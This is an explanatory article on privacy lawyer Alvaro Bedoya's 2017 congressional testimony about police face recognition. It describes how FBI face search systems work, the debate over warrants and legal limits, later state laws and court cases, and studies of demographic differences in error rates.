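# Alvaro Bedoya's Testimony and Advocacy on Face Recognition and Biometric Privacy

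## Bedoya, face recognition and the 2017 hearing

Alvaro Bedoya is an American privacy lawyer who has spent much of his career on face recognition, software that identifies people or verifies their identity by comparing images of their faces with stored ones. On March 22, 2017, he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that almost nothing in American law limited how police used the technology, and that Congress should set limits. Between 2015 and 2018, he also challenged companies that scan customers' faces and defended the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), an Illinois statute that requires them to get consent first. The FBI, the biometrics industry and critics of BIPA disputed much of what he argued.

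Bedoya came to face recognition as a congressional aide. According to the résumé he later filed with the Senate Commerce Committee, he joined the staff of Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, in July 2009 and became chief counsel to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law in January 2011. In 2012 he organized a hearing on face recognition. New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group that backed his later nomination to federal office, calls it the first in Congress on the subject.

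In August 2014 Bedoya left the Senate to found the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school. Two years later the center published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a year-long investigation of police face recognition that he co-wrote. On his résumé he credits the report with bringing about the 2017 hearing. His claim is plausible, because the background notes on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's web page for the hearing, *Committee to Review Law Enforcement's Policies on Facial Recognition Technology* (2017), open with the center's estimate that nearly one in two Americans is in a face recognition database that police can use.

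Bedoya joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, in May 2022. President Trump fired him and fellow commissioner Rebecca Slaughter on the same day in March 2025. Bedoya called his firing illegal and continued to claim his seat until he resigned that June. In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's firing in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### How a face search works

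The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described how face recognition works in *Face Recognition Technology* (2016). In the first step, enrollment, an agency takes photos of people whose identity it knows. The software reduces each face to a string of numbers, called a face template, and the agency stores the template with the person's name and details.

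The search starts when an investigator has a picture, called the probe photo, of an unknown person, such as a frame from a cash machine's camera. The software computes a template from the probe photo, compares it with every template in the database, and gives each pair a single similarity score. It returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list. A person then decides whether any of them is the person in the probe photo.

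Accounts differ on what the numbers in a template represent. Benji Hutchinson, who spoke for the biometrics industry at the 2017 hearing, gave the number of pixels between the eyes as an example, according to the committee's published transcript, *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). GAO also mentions the distance between the eyes. But Kimberly Del Greco, the FBI official at the same hearing, wrote in her *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco* (2017) that the software has no model of what a face is. Its developers keep whatever patterns are most useful for matching, she wrote, and those patterns do not correspond one-to-one with eyes, nose or mouth. If she is right, an officer cannot tell from two templates why the software scored them as similar and can only look at the photos.

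Some face recognition systems apply a cutoff. The Defense Department's, for example, treats any score below a set threshold as no match and sends anything above it to two human examiners. The FBI's mugshot system has no cutoff. A police officer asks for between 2 and 50 faces, with 20 as the default, and GAO found that the system always returns the number requested, even when none is a close match. If the person in the probe photo has never had a mugshot taken, an officer using the default still gets 20 faces, all of other people. Michigan officials told GAO that they always ask for 50 because the right face may rank well below the top 10 or 20 when the probe photo is blurry.

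A face recognition system can link a face to the wrong person (a false match) or fail to return the right person even though that person is in the database (a miss). To guard against false matches, the FBI relies on human review and a rule that a candidate is an "investigative lead" and can never be the sole basis for police action. Human review does less to prevent misses, because a reviewer cannot pick out a face that the software left off the list.

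The searches described so far try to identify an unknown person. The same software can also check a claimed identity by comparing two photos, as when a traveler's face has to match a passport. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes bans on police use, distinguishes between these one-to-many and one-to-one comparisons in its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019). One-to-one comparison is probably the easier task when the traveler is cooperative and the light is good. But by 2017 the FBI's own forensic examiners, who compare pairs of images for use as evidence, had concluded that automated face recognition was not good enough for that work, as Del Greco disclosed in a footnote.

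Real-time face scanning software automatically compares every face that passes a camera with a watch list, without anyone first picking out a suspect. Bedoya told the committee that he knew of six major police agencies that had bought such systems, said they were using them, or announced plans to do so. He added that about a quarter of body-camera makers were preparing for face recognition. Hutchinson answered that nobody had yet deployed it on body cameras, and both men agreed that live systems used watch lists far smaller than a state's file of drivers. Del Greco said that her part of the FBI did not use real-time scanning and that she could not speak for the rest.

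### The FBI's two operations

In 2017 the FBI ran two separate face recognition operations, and much of the confusion at the hearing came from members and witnesses talking about different ones.

The Interstate Photo System is a national mugshot database within Next Generation Identification, the system that replaced the FBI's old fingerprint database at an estimated cost of $1.2 billion. The FBI began a pilot of the photo system in December 2011 and opened the full service in April 2015. The database held about 30 million photos of some 16.9 million people at the end of 2015, and more than 50 million photos by the time of the hearing. State and local police submit a probe photo through their state agency and automatically receive a list of candidates, which no one at the FBI reviews first. States ran over 20,000 searches between December 2011 and December 2015, with one state accounting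 for more than 14,000 of them and another for fewer than 20.

In her written statement, Del Greco called this system "a repository solely of mugshots", and she at first told the committee that the FBI had no other photos. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that it also held civil photos, which people submit for things like background checks and job licenses. Del Greco then acknowledged the civil photos but said that police could not search them. GAO's account supports Lynch's point, putting civil photos at a little under a fifth of the total. Del Greco was nearly right about what police could search. Searches run only against the criminal file, but if police arrest someone whose civil photo is already in the database, the FBI links that photo to the new criminal record, and it can then appear in a candidate list.

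The other operation, FACE Services (for Facial Analysis, Comparison, and Evaluation), started in August 2011 and works for the FBI's own agents. An agent sends a probe photo with a form that names the databases to search. One of the unit's 29 image specialists runs the photo against the mugshots and, if the agent wants, against collections that other agencies own. At the end of 2015 these included the State Department's visa photos, passport photos under a trial arrangement, a Defense Department database of people detained abroad, and driver's license photos from 16 states. By the time of the hearing, there were 18 states. The specialist reviews the results and sends the agent the one or two best candidates, or nothing if none looks right. State and local police receive the raw list without this review.

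Together these collections held more than 411 million photos. The figure counts photos, not people, and many of the people pictured are foreigners who had applied for visas, so it does not mean that the FBI could search for every American. Lynch testified that most outside estimates were around 50 million until GAO published the real number in May 2016. The total later grew to more than 641 million, with 21 state databases, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Between August 2011 and December 2015, agents requested almost 215,000 searches of outside databases, about 36,000 of which included driver's license photos.

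Del Greco and Bedoya disagreed over whether the FBI "had" those license photos. Del Greco insisted that it did not, because the states kept them. Bedoya called this a technicality, since who can use a database matters much more than who owns it. He had the stronger argument, because an FBI agent could have a Michigan driver's license photo compared with a suspect's face even though the state kept it.

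### The late privacy assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a federal agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops systems like these, and to publish the assessment where practicable. The assessment covers how the agency will collect, store and share personal information. Federal guidance calls for an update when the system changes significantly.

The FBI published a privacy impact assessment for the Interstate Photo System in 2008, while the project was still being studied. It did not publish a new one until September 2015, after it had run the pilot, replaced the underlying fingerprint system and begun handling real cases. FACE Services had no assessment until May 2015. A separate notice under the Privacy Act of 1974, which tells people what kinds of records an agency keeps on them, dated from 1999 and did not mention face recognition. Justice Department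 lawyers had decided that its phrase "related criminal justice information" covered the photos. The FBI published a revised notice on May 5, 2016, eleven days before GAO's report came out.

People at the hearing gave different figures for the delay. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, said that the FBI had used face recognition for five years without the required assessment. Diana Maurer, who testified for GAO, said over three years. Lynch, counting from the 2008 document, said that the mugshot system's update had taken seven. By GAO's dates, each operation was in use for about three years and nine months before its assessment was published, so Maurer was right and Chaffetz overstated the delay.

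The FBI argued that the mugshot system was not really operational during the pilot, because states could search only part of the criminal file, and that its privacy lawyers had advised on every stage and kept revising internal drafts. GAO did not accept these arguments. The pilot searches assisted actual investigations, and unpublished drafts do not inform the public. The pilot argument also does not apply to FACE Services, which supported live FBI cases from the month it opened.

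When Chaffetz asked Del Greco why the Bureau had not followed the law, she deferred to the Justice Department. "You are DOJ," he replied. GAO had made six recommendations on privacy and accuracy, and the department had rejected three outright, including one to find out why the assessments were late. It still disagreed with three on the day of the hearing, according to GAO's written testimony, *Face Recognition Technology* (2017). In June 2019, Goodwin reported to the House for GAO that the FBI and the department had taken some of the steps but had more to do (*Face Recognition Technology*, 2019).

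### The hearing of March 22, 2017

The full committee met at 9:30 in the morning in the Rayburn House Office Building and finished a little over two hours later. Chaffetz, of Utah, presided, with Elijah Cummings of Maryland as the senior Democrat. Six witnesses testified under oath, with five minutes each for an opening statement:

| Witness | Spoke for |
|---|---|
| Kimberly Del Greco | The FBI division that runs both face recognition operations |
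| Diana Maurer | GAO |
| Charles Romine | The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software |
| Alvaro Bedoya | Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology |
| Benji Hutchinson | The International Biometrics + Identity Association, a trade group with 27 member companies |
| Jennifer Lynch | The Electronic Frontier Foundation |

Hutchinson worked for NEC Corporation of America, a member of the trade group. Lynch had also testified in 2012 before the Senate subcommittee Bedoya worked for at the time.

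Bedoya began by saying that face recognition gave police a new ability to identify people from a distance and in secret, and soon perhaps to identify everyone on a street at once. Before, police had to walk up to someone and ask. He said that no federal law controlled this and no court decision limited it. He did not ask for a ban. He told the members that with the right protections the technology "can and will be a tool for good", and that their task was to write safeguards that would let police do their job.

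Members of both parties were receptive to Bedoya. Chaffetz questioned why the government should fill databases with the faces of people under no suspicion, and asked Del Greco whether she would like everybody's fingerprints and DNA too. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, said he was working on model legislation with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with help from Bedoya and others. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican whose son was a police detective, was appalled that nobody had told him his license photo would be open to face recognition searches. Cummings had spent six nights among the Baltimore crowds protesting the death of Freddie Gray in 2015, and supposed that the police now had his picture.

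The critics were not hostile to face recognition itself. Cummings wanted police to have the most advanced technology available, and Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, thanked the FBI for helping to catch a bomber in her district within 48 hours. Even the industry's witness called audits reasonable and said that existing rules should be strengthened where necessary. Del Greco was more or less alone in defending the existing arrangements.

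This is the only hearing on police face recognition for which a congressional record of Bedoya's testimony has been found. He may have testified at others. Silicon Flatirons' *Alvaro Bedoya*, a short biography, says he testified before Congress and state legislatures but gives no dates or subjects. When the House committee held another hearing on the topic on May 22, 2019, his colleague Clare Garvie spoke for the center, according to the witness list in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Bedoya appeared before senators in person on November 17, 2021, as a nominee to the FTC. He said there that he supported uses of face recognition such as identity verification if companies collected the data openly and with people's permission, and that he would look harder at opaque collection, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Nominee Bedoya Calls for Scrutiny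 of Facial Recognition Tech* (2021).

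## What limits should bind police searches

Bedoya based his testimony on *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), a survey his center had published five months earlier. GAO had by then told the public something about the FBI's searches, but very little was known about searches by state and local police. Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle tried for a year to learn more about them.

Bedoya and his coauthors sent public records requests to more than 100 police agencies. Ninety gave some kind of substantive answer, and together they provided over 15,000 pages. At least 52 agencies had used or bought face recognition, including eight that had since dropped it. New York City's police refused the request entirely.

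None of the 52 agencies produced anything to suggest that its officers needed a warrant before a search. Only the Nebraska State Patrol limited searches to one kind of crime, identity theft. Bedoya also told the committee that most agencies did not require reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a person is involved in a crime. His own survey doesn't quite support that. The researchers could establish the rule at only 24 of the 52 agencies. Ten of those required reasonable suspicion, and three required probable cause, the stronger factual basis a judge needs before issuing a warrant. So a slim majority of the agencies whose rules were known required some suspicion.

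The survey's best-known finding, that police can search the faces of about half of American adults, comes from counting drivers. The researchers confirmed that 26 states let police search license photos or request such searches. Those states had 117.7 million adult drivers in 2014, or 48 percent of the country's adults. By the hearing, Bedoya was citing 125 million and 51 percent, and he told the committee that 32 of its 44 members were among them. The figure measures how many people police could search for, not how many ever appeared on a candidate list.

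### Bedoya's case for limits

Bedoya's first point was that face recognition lets police identify people from a distance and in secret. People cannot challenge a search they never learn about. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, told its deputies to ask for consent before photographing someone for identification, but let them photograph people without it in a public place if they did not hinder the person's movement. The office also encouraged deputies to use the technology "whenever practical".

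Bedoya then turned to consent, arguing that people stand for a license photo because they want to drive and do not expect police to search it like a criminal's fingerprint. The Pinellas sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, had told the researchers that "driving is a privilege." They answered that in much of rural America it is closer to a necessity. They also pointed out that the FBI's DNA database came almost entirely from arrests and crime scenes, and that its fingerprints still came mainly from arrests. About 80 percent of the photos in its face recognition network came from other sources. Bedoya's side described these as photos of law-abiding Americans, but many were of foreign visa applicants. Still, relying mostly on photos that did not come from arrests was a change from earlier practice.

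Mitchell asked what police had to show before they searched. Bedoya replied that the FBI could open an investigation and run a search on "mere allegation or information", and that a state agency needed only a criminal justice purpose. Del Greco did not really dispute this. She said the FBI checked that an agency was authorized to use its system, and left the rest to the agency's own rules and state law. Garvie and colleagues found that the FBI's own unit was one of at least three agencies that expressly allowed searches to identify witnesses, not just suspects.

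Bedoya's evidence that face recognition might deter protest was weaker. He told the committee about a college student who had been arrested for peaceful civil disobedience, was now in at least two face recognition databases, and was afraid to show her face at protests. He also cited FBI slides showing how the technology could be used on crowds at 2008 presidential campaign rallies. The slides show that someone at the FBI had considered this use, but not that agents carried it out. Stronger support came from a privacy assessment drafted in 2011, in which the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and several state police agencies acknowledged that surveillance can lead people to censor themselves.

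Of the 52 agencies, only Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation had a face recognition policy that expressly addressed political and religious activity. When Cummings said that Ohio prohibited using face recognition on such activity, Bedoya corrected him, saying that Ohio "actively discourages it". Bedoya's own report had called the rule a prohibition, but his correction was right because the rule exempts surveillance that "furthers an official law enforcement activity", which could cover a great deal.

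His last complaint was that almost nobody checked for misuse. An FBI official had assured the Senate in 2012 that the Bureau would conduct audits, yet GAO found that it had not audited any of its roughly 36,000 searches of state license databases. Nine of the 52 agencies said they audited searches, and only the Michigan State Police supplied records to prove it. Gualtieri, whose system handled about 8,000 searches a month, said, "We don't police our users." By the time of the hearing, the FBI had started to include face recognition in its audits of states and had finished four. Del Greco said the FBI would audit its own unit in 2018.

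### The Fourth Amendment argument

Dennis Ross, a Florida Republican, asked whether the Constitution already protected people. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Bedoya thought license photos met this test. He said that no court had ruled on the question, but that the Supreme Court had signaled in *Knotts* and *Jones* that people deserve protection from some kinds of dragnet tracking.

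Those cases help him less than he implied. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that police did not conduct a search when they followed a car on public roads with a radio beeper, but it left open how it would rule on dragnet surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court ruled against the police because they had physically attached a GPS device to a car. Five justices were willing to treat long-term tracking as a search in itself, but that was not the holding.

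Both cases concerned following someone's movements, so they are most useful against real-time face scanning, which could follow a person from camera to camera. A single comparison of a robber's photo with a license file identifies him but doesn't show where he has been, and a court might well see it as a faster way of leafing through photos. Ross also asked whether a sign warning of surveillance would defeat any expectation of privacy. Jennifer Lynch said no, because police could not make searching every house lawful by announcing it in advance.

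The First Amendment was not a more certain basis for limits. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous speech and stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members. But in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it ruled that people could not challenge military surveillance of public meetings in court without showing that the surveillance had directly harmed them. Because the case law was so unsettled, Bedoya had good reason to ask Congress for rules instead of waiting for a court.

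### The proposed tiers

Cummings asked how to keep the technology from stifling protest, and Bedoya proposed rules that grew stricter as searches became more secret or reached more innocent people. He had already told Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, his position on real-time scanning. The survey report included a model bill based on the same ideas.

| Type of search | What Bedoya told the committee | The model bill |
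|---|---|---|
| Officer meets the person face to face | Reasonable suspicion of a crime | The same, for searches of mugshots |
| Covert search of mugshots | Felonies only | Reasonable suspicion of a crime that carries more than a year in prison |
| Search of license photos | A public vote in the state, then a warrant based on probable cause | A court order based on probable cause, only for crimes on the federal wiretap list, and only if ordinary methods have failed or look unlikely to work |
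| Real-time face scanning | Only "very specific threats, very specific occasions" | A court order based on probable cause, in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, at named places, for up to seven days at a time |

The bill made exceptions for identifying crime victims, missing children, the dead and people under arrest. In an emergency, police could search license photos immediately and apply to a judge within 12 hours. Every six months, the operator of a mugshot database would have to remove people who had been released without charge or not convicted.

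Bedoya also wanted audits, independent public tests for bias, and reports like those required by the Wiretap Act, the 1968 law on intercepting private calls. The model bill would have required police to audit their searches every year and prosecutors to report how many searches police ran, for which crimes, and how many arrests and convictions followed.

Bedoya told the committee that the citizens of a state should vote on searches of license photos, whereas the report recommended a vote of the legislature. The federal version of the model bill required neither vote. It would have let police search license photos under a court order unless state law forbade it, even in states that had never considered the question.

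The other difference concerns minor crimes. Bedoya told Stephen Lynch that the technology should be aimed at serious criminals, but the rule he gave Cummings for license photos did not mention how serious the crime had to be. Read literally, it would let a judge approve a search of every driver's photo in the state over a misdemeanor for which police could not search mugshots. The model bill added a requirement that the crime be serious.

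### An invented case

Suppose a woman at a march spray-paints a slogan on a federal courthouse. The damage is slight, so the crime is a misdemeanor. She leaves before anyone stops her, and investigators have only a bystander's photo.

If an officer had caught her at the wall, Bedoya's first tier would have let him photograph her and search the mugshots, because he would have had reasonable suspicion. But police have only the bystander's photo, so the search would be covert, and the second tier rules it out. The model bill also bars them from searching the license photos, since minor vandalism is not on the wiretap list. They cannot look for her with live cameras either, because nobody's life is in danger. They would have to ask around or hope that someone recognized her.

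Under the 2017 rules, the city's police could send the photo to the FBI's mugshot system, which accepted searches for any crime and returned 20 faces by default. If the FBI opened its own case, an agent could also have her face compared with license photos from as many as 18 states. No judge would be involved at any point. The agent could also ask for the names of the marchers standing next to her, as possible witnesses, which Bedoya's tiers would forbid because nobody suspects those marchers of anything.

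Under Bedoya's rule, the woman may get away with it, as would plenty of shoplifters. Garvie and colleagues accepted this because nobody outside the police sees a covert search, and an officer could use an offense as trivial as jaywalking as a pretext for identifying a peaceful protester. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends largely on how often officers would misuse searches this way. In 2017 nobody knew, because hardly anyone had audited the searches.

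### The case for the existing rules

Del Greco argued that the software only speeds up the mugshot searches police have done for decades. A search does not establish that anyone committed a crime. At the FBI's unit, trained specialists screen the results first, and the agent still has to investigate. On this view, a driver whose photo the software compares and rejects has lost very little. The FBI's figures lend this some support. Of 36,420 searches of state license and mugshot databases, only 210 produced a likely candidate, so agents rarely received a driver's name.

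But a success rate of 0.6 percent is also a weak justification for opening the license files of 16 states. Del Greco's description also fitted her own unit much better than it fitted police in general. Garvie and colleagues could identify only eight systems, including the FBI unit's, in which designated staff routinely checked the results before passing them to officers. A lead can also harm the person it points to. As Jennifer Lynch told the committee, everyone on a list of leads may have to explain where they were on a given day, which many people cannot do.

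The industry's best example was John Robert Jones, whom Hutchinson described in the hearing transcript published by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In 1974 a court found Jones guilty of murdering another soldier at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. He escaped after three years in prison and lived under a false name for more than 37 years. The US Marshals then had his photo compared with Florida's license photos. The software matched it to a license he had obtained by fraud in 1981, and fingerprints confirmed his identity.

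This is a strong argument against closing license databases to police altogether, but a weak one against Bedoya's tiers. Jones was a convicted murderer who had escaped from prison, so a judge would readily have approved the search, and after 37 years a day's delay to get the order would not have mattered. A warrant requirement hinders police when they have a photo and little else, or when the crime is common and minor.

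### The dispute over the 1994 driver's privacy law

Del Greco also argued that the searches were lawful. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts what state motor vehicle departments may do with drivers' personal information, but lets them share it with law enforcement. She added that the FBI's lawyers worked with each state's lawyers before signing an agreement, and that the FBI would not have agreements with all 50 states because some did not allow face recognition.

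Bedoya answered that Congress passed the law seven years before the country's first police face recognition system began operating in 2001. He said Congress plainly had in mind an officer asking for one person's photo, and he did not believe the law allowed the FBI to search everyone's. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, agreed and told Del Greco that she was on "very shaky legal grounds".

Del Greco's reading of the statute was stronger than Connolly allowed. The exception covers use by any government agency, including law enforcement, in carrying out its functions, and such broad wording can apply to technology that Congress did not foresee. The model bill would have amended the 1994 law to stop motor vehicle departments from opening their face recognition systems to police without a court order. Its drafters wrote in a note that the change was needed "to prevent loopholes", which suggests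 they were not confident that the existing text prevented such access.

Bedoya's argument is stronger as a point about democratic consent. Neither Congress nor most state legislatures ever debated whether police should be able to search the faces of all drivers. The survey found only two states whose laws expressly allowed face recognition searches of license photos. Vermont law barred the state's motor vehicle department from using biometrics to identify license applicants, yet the state was searching 1.8 million license and ID photos for the FBI. That conflict also makes it harder to rely on Del Greco's assurance that lawyers on both sides had checked.

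The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform noted after the hearing that the FBI still planned to keep seeking agreements with states. Two years later, Del Greco was still citing older legislation as the basis for those agreements, according to a hearing summary by the House Oversight Democrats (2019).

### Between audits and bans

Bedoya told the committee that "Do we allow face recognition, or do we ban it?" was the wrong question. The industry was willing to accept some limits. Hutchinson accepted audits and opposed tracking people solely because of their race or religion, but he did not offer to support a warrant requirement. Jennifer Lynch, whose position was close to Bedoya's, wanted warrants for real-time scanning and for any search of non-criminal photos. Stephen Lynch suggested deleting the photos of everyone who was not under suspicion.

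Bedoya's report allowed for bans. It asked police to stop searching license photos until their legislatures had voted, and notes to the model bill gave replacement wording for lawmakers who wanted to ban those searches or real-time scanning outright.

By 2019 more people wanted to stop face recognition first and write rules later. At a House Committee on Oversight and Reform hearing that June, Cummings entered into the record a coalition letter calling for a federal moratorium. Guliani (2019), testifying for the American Civil Liberties Union, said government use was already harming people across the country. ITIF replied that bans and moratoriums would make police less effective at protecting their communities, though it agreed that Congress should do more to make government use fair and reliable. Bedoya's 2017 position falls between a moratorium and ITIF's view, and the Jones case shows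 why someone might stop short of a ban.

### The law since 2017

Congress did not adopt his tiers. Ted Lieu, who was working on model legislation with Jordan at the time of the hearing, introduced a Facial Recognition Act in 2022 that would have required a warrant and limited searches to serious violent felonies. It did not pass, and as of the end of 2025, no federal statute set general limits on police face recognition.

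Several states went further. Washington's 2020 law generally requires a warrant for real-time identification and persistent tracking. Since 2021, Maine has required police to have probable cause to believe that the unknown person committed a serious crime, but they do not need a judge's approval. Montana's 2023 law comes closest to Bedoya's third tier because it requires a warrant and limits searches to serious crimes. A Maryland legislator offered a bill after the center's survey appeared, according to Georgetown Law's web page *The Perpetual Line-Up*, but the state did not pass a law until 2024. That law restricts searches to a list of serious crimes and bars police from using a match as their only grounds for probable cause, but it does not require a warrant.

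The courts have moved partway toward Bedoya's position. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a phone's location history, even though a phone company holds the records. That supports his argument that people keep some privacy in information they give to others. But the Court called its decision narrow and said it did not question ordinary tools such as security cameras. It has not decided whether a face recognition search is a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court addressed secrecy at trial, ordering prosecutors to give a defendant details of the face recognition system that had picked him out.

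Federal immigration officers now use face recognition in street encounters. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given officers a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photos, including photos of travelers taken at the border. According to an internal document the site published later that year, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens.

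Bedoya wrote his first tier for encounters like these, in which the person can see the officer. It would require reasonable suspicion of a crime, but being in the country without permission is often only a civil violation. The app also searches photos of ordinary travelers, who are much more like the license holders in his proposal than like people with mugshots.

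## Whether face recognition fails some groups more often

Bedoya also warned that face recognition could lead police to innocent people, and that some groups might be at greater risk. He told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that New York's police system had misidentified at least five people. He was cautious about group differences, saying that research co-written by the FBI "suggests" the software makes more mistakes when it looks for African Americans, women and young people, according to the committee's published transcript.

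### The 2012 study

In *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), Klare, Burge and colleagues tested six algorithms on 102,942 mugshots from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida. One of the five authors worked for the FBI. Three of the algorithms were commercial products, and two others compared faces by fixed rules not learned from example photos. The researchers built the sixth themselves so that they could train it on one group at a time and see what changed.

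They took up to 8,000 people from each group, with two mugshots of each person. For each group they set a cutoff at which the software would accept 0.1 percent of pairs showing different people. Then they counted how many pairs showing the same person it accepted. The commercial products scored as follows, in percent:

| Product | Black | White | Women | Men | Ages 18–30 | Ages 30–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
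| A | 88.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 94.6 |
| B | 81.3 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| C | 74.0 | 79.8 | 70.3 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 80.7 |

Cummings told the hearing that leading algorithms were 5 to 10 percent less accurate on African Americans than on white people, which fits these results. The gap looks worse in error rates, as Product A missed 11.3 percent of the Black pairs, about twice the 5.6 percent it missed of the white pairs.

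These errors were misses, which is consistent with Bedoya's wording about what happens when the software "looks for" someone. Jennifer Lynch went further and testified that the software "misidentifies" African Americans more often, which the study had not measured. The researchers also set a separate cutoff for each group, whereas a police system normally uses one for everybody. Their results therefore don't show whether the weakness would lead to extra misses, extra false matches or both in police use.

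Lynch blamed training photos that showed mostly white people and men. The study partly supports her. Training the sixth algorithm only on Black faces made it nearly two points more accurate on them than balanced training did. But after balanced training, it still did worse on Black faces than on white ones, and so did the two algorithms that had no training.

*The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 survey by Bedoya's center, argues in its chapter "Racial Bias" that because police arrest African Americans at higher rates, they probably also search for them more often and hold more of their mugshots. Police may therefore be overusing the software on the people it recognizes least well. Two major face recognition companies told the center that they did not test their algorithms for racial bias.

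### The FBI's accuracy test

The FBI last tested its mugshot system in 2011, before fully deploying it. Diana Maurer of GAO testified that the right person appeared among 50 candidates 86 percent of the time, one point above the FBI's requirement. An officer who asked for the default 20 faces would probably have missed the right person more often, because the test also counted matches ranked 21st to 50th.

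Lynch told the committee that the system "was incapable of accurate identification at least 15 percent of the time." Chaffetz described the result correctly when he said that about one search in seven returned only innocent people even though the target was in the database. People often misreport the 15 percent as the share of searches in which the system named the wrong person, but the test did not measure false matches, and even a successful search returned 49 wrong faces along with the right one.

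A search that misses the suspect can still harm someone innocent. Bedoya explained in an interview published by WESA, a Pittsburgh public radio station, that the FBI's system still gives the investigator a full list of lookalikes. He expected those lookalikes to be mostly African Americans, women and young people. This is plausible for race, since the software ranks faces by resemblance, but neither the FBI nor Klare and colleagues had measured it.

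GAO had urged the FBI to test for false matches, and the FBI refused. Del Greco said that a false match rate applies to searches that return a single match, whereas the FBI's system returned a list for a person to review. She had a technical point, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns anybody. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system that always returns a full list has a rate of 100 percent by definition. That is hardly reassuring, and the FBI still did not know how often a reviewer picked the wrong face from the list, which was the figure it most needed.

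### How false matches add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. Comparing one person's face with 50 million photos would then produce about 50 false matches. If the rate were ten times higher for some group, a search for one of its members would produce about 500.

This simple version applies the same rate to every photo in the database. But most false matches are between people of the same sex and similar ancestry, so their number also depends on who is in the database. NIST's general rule multiplies terms for who gets searched, how often the software confuses them with others, and who is in the database.

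Arrests affect two of the three factors, the number of searches for a group's members and the number of their mugshots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups are the same size and the software is equally accurate on both, but police arrest one group twice as often. If that doubles both the searches and the mugshots, the group gets four times as many false matches. The center's point about policing therefore does not depend on the software being biased.

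A stricter cutoff reduces false matches but causes more misses. It does not make the groups equal, because the same cutoff can give one group a much higher false match rate than another. NIST advises setting the cutoff for the group with the highest false match rate. On the FBI's system, an officer using the default would see 20 faces, not 500. For a group with a high false match rate, those 20 would probably look more like the suspect, making the reviewer's job harder. The arithmetic also does not apply to some newer algorithms, which do not compare the probe photo with every face in turn. Their false matches stay roughly level as the database grows.

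Human review catches some of these errors but shouldn't be expected to catch most of them. The Federation of American Scientists' policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on the same hard cases they do. Reviewers are also worse at telling apart faces of other races, as Lynch told the committee.

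### The replies and NIST's tests

Cummings asked Del Greco whether unequal error rates concerned her. She answered that the FBI's requirements for the system "did not include tone or ethnicity" and that its results came from a mathematical computation. Seattle's police had likewise told the public that their software "does not see race". Neither statement settles whether error rates are unequal, because the two fixed-rule algorithms in the 2012 study also took no account of race and still did worse on Black faces.

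Hutchinson, speaking for the industry, gave a better reply. He said that high-performing algorithms had error rates as low as 1 percent and that vendors deliberately trained their software on people of different races, ages and sexes. He conceded that some tests had found differences between groups and that accuracy depended heavily on photo quality.

In December 2019 NIST published a much larger test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photos. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one, according to Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*. In database searches, African American women had the highest false match rates, MIT Technology Review reported. If vendors were training on varied data, it was not enough to prevent these disparities in many of their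 algorithms.

The industry drew a different lesson from the same test. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stressed that the most accurate algorithms showed "undetectable" differences between groups. NIST had written this about false matches in searches by some highly accurate algorithms, in a summary that Explore AI Ethics (2019) reposted. These critics were right that a racial gap is not inherent in face recognition, but the finding did not show that police were using the algorithms without one.

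Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. The Federation of American Scientists describes a system that missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches of 1.6 million mugshots, with a cutoff that let through a false match about once in 300 searches. That is far better than the 1 percent Hutchinson cited. Errors rise quickly with worse photos. The best system at matching mugshots missed about one person in 30 when it compared kiosk photos with visa photos, and surveillance images are usually even harder to match.

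The gaps between groups have shrunk less reliably. In its December 2025 explanation, NIST wrote that false match rates differ between groups much more than miss rates do, and that most algorithms still produce more false matches for African and Asian faces and for women. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that, among the ten best one-to-one systems as of March 2025, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The photos were good, so blurry images cannot explain the difference.

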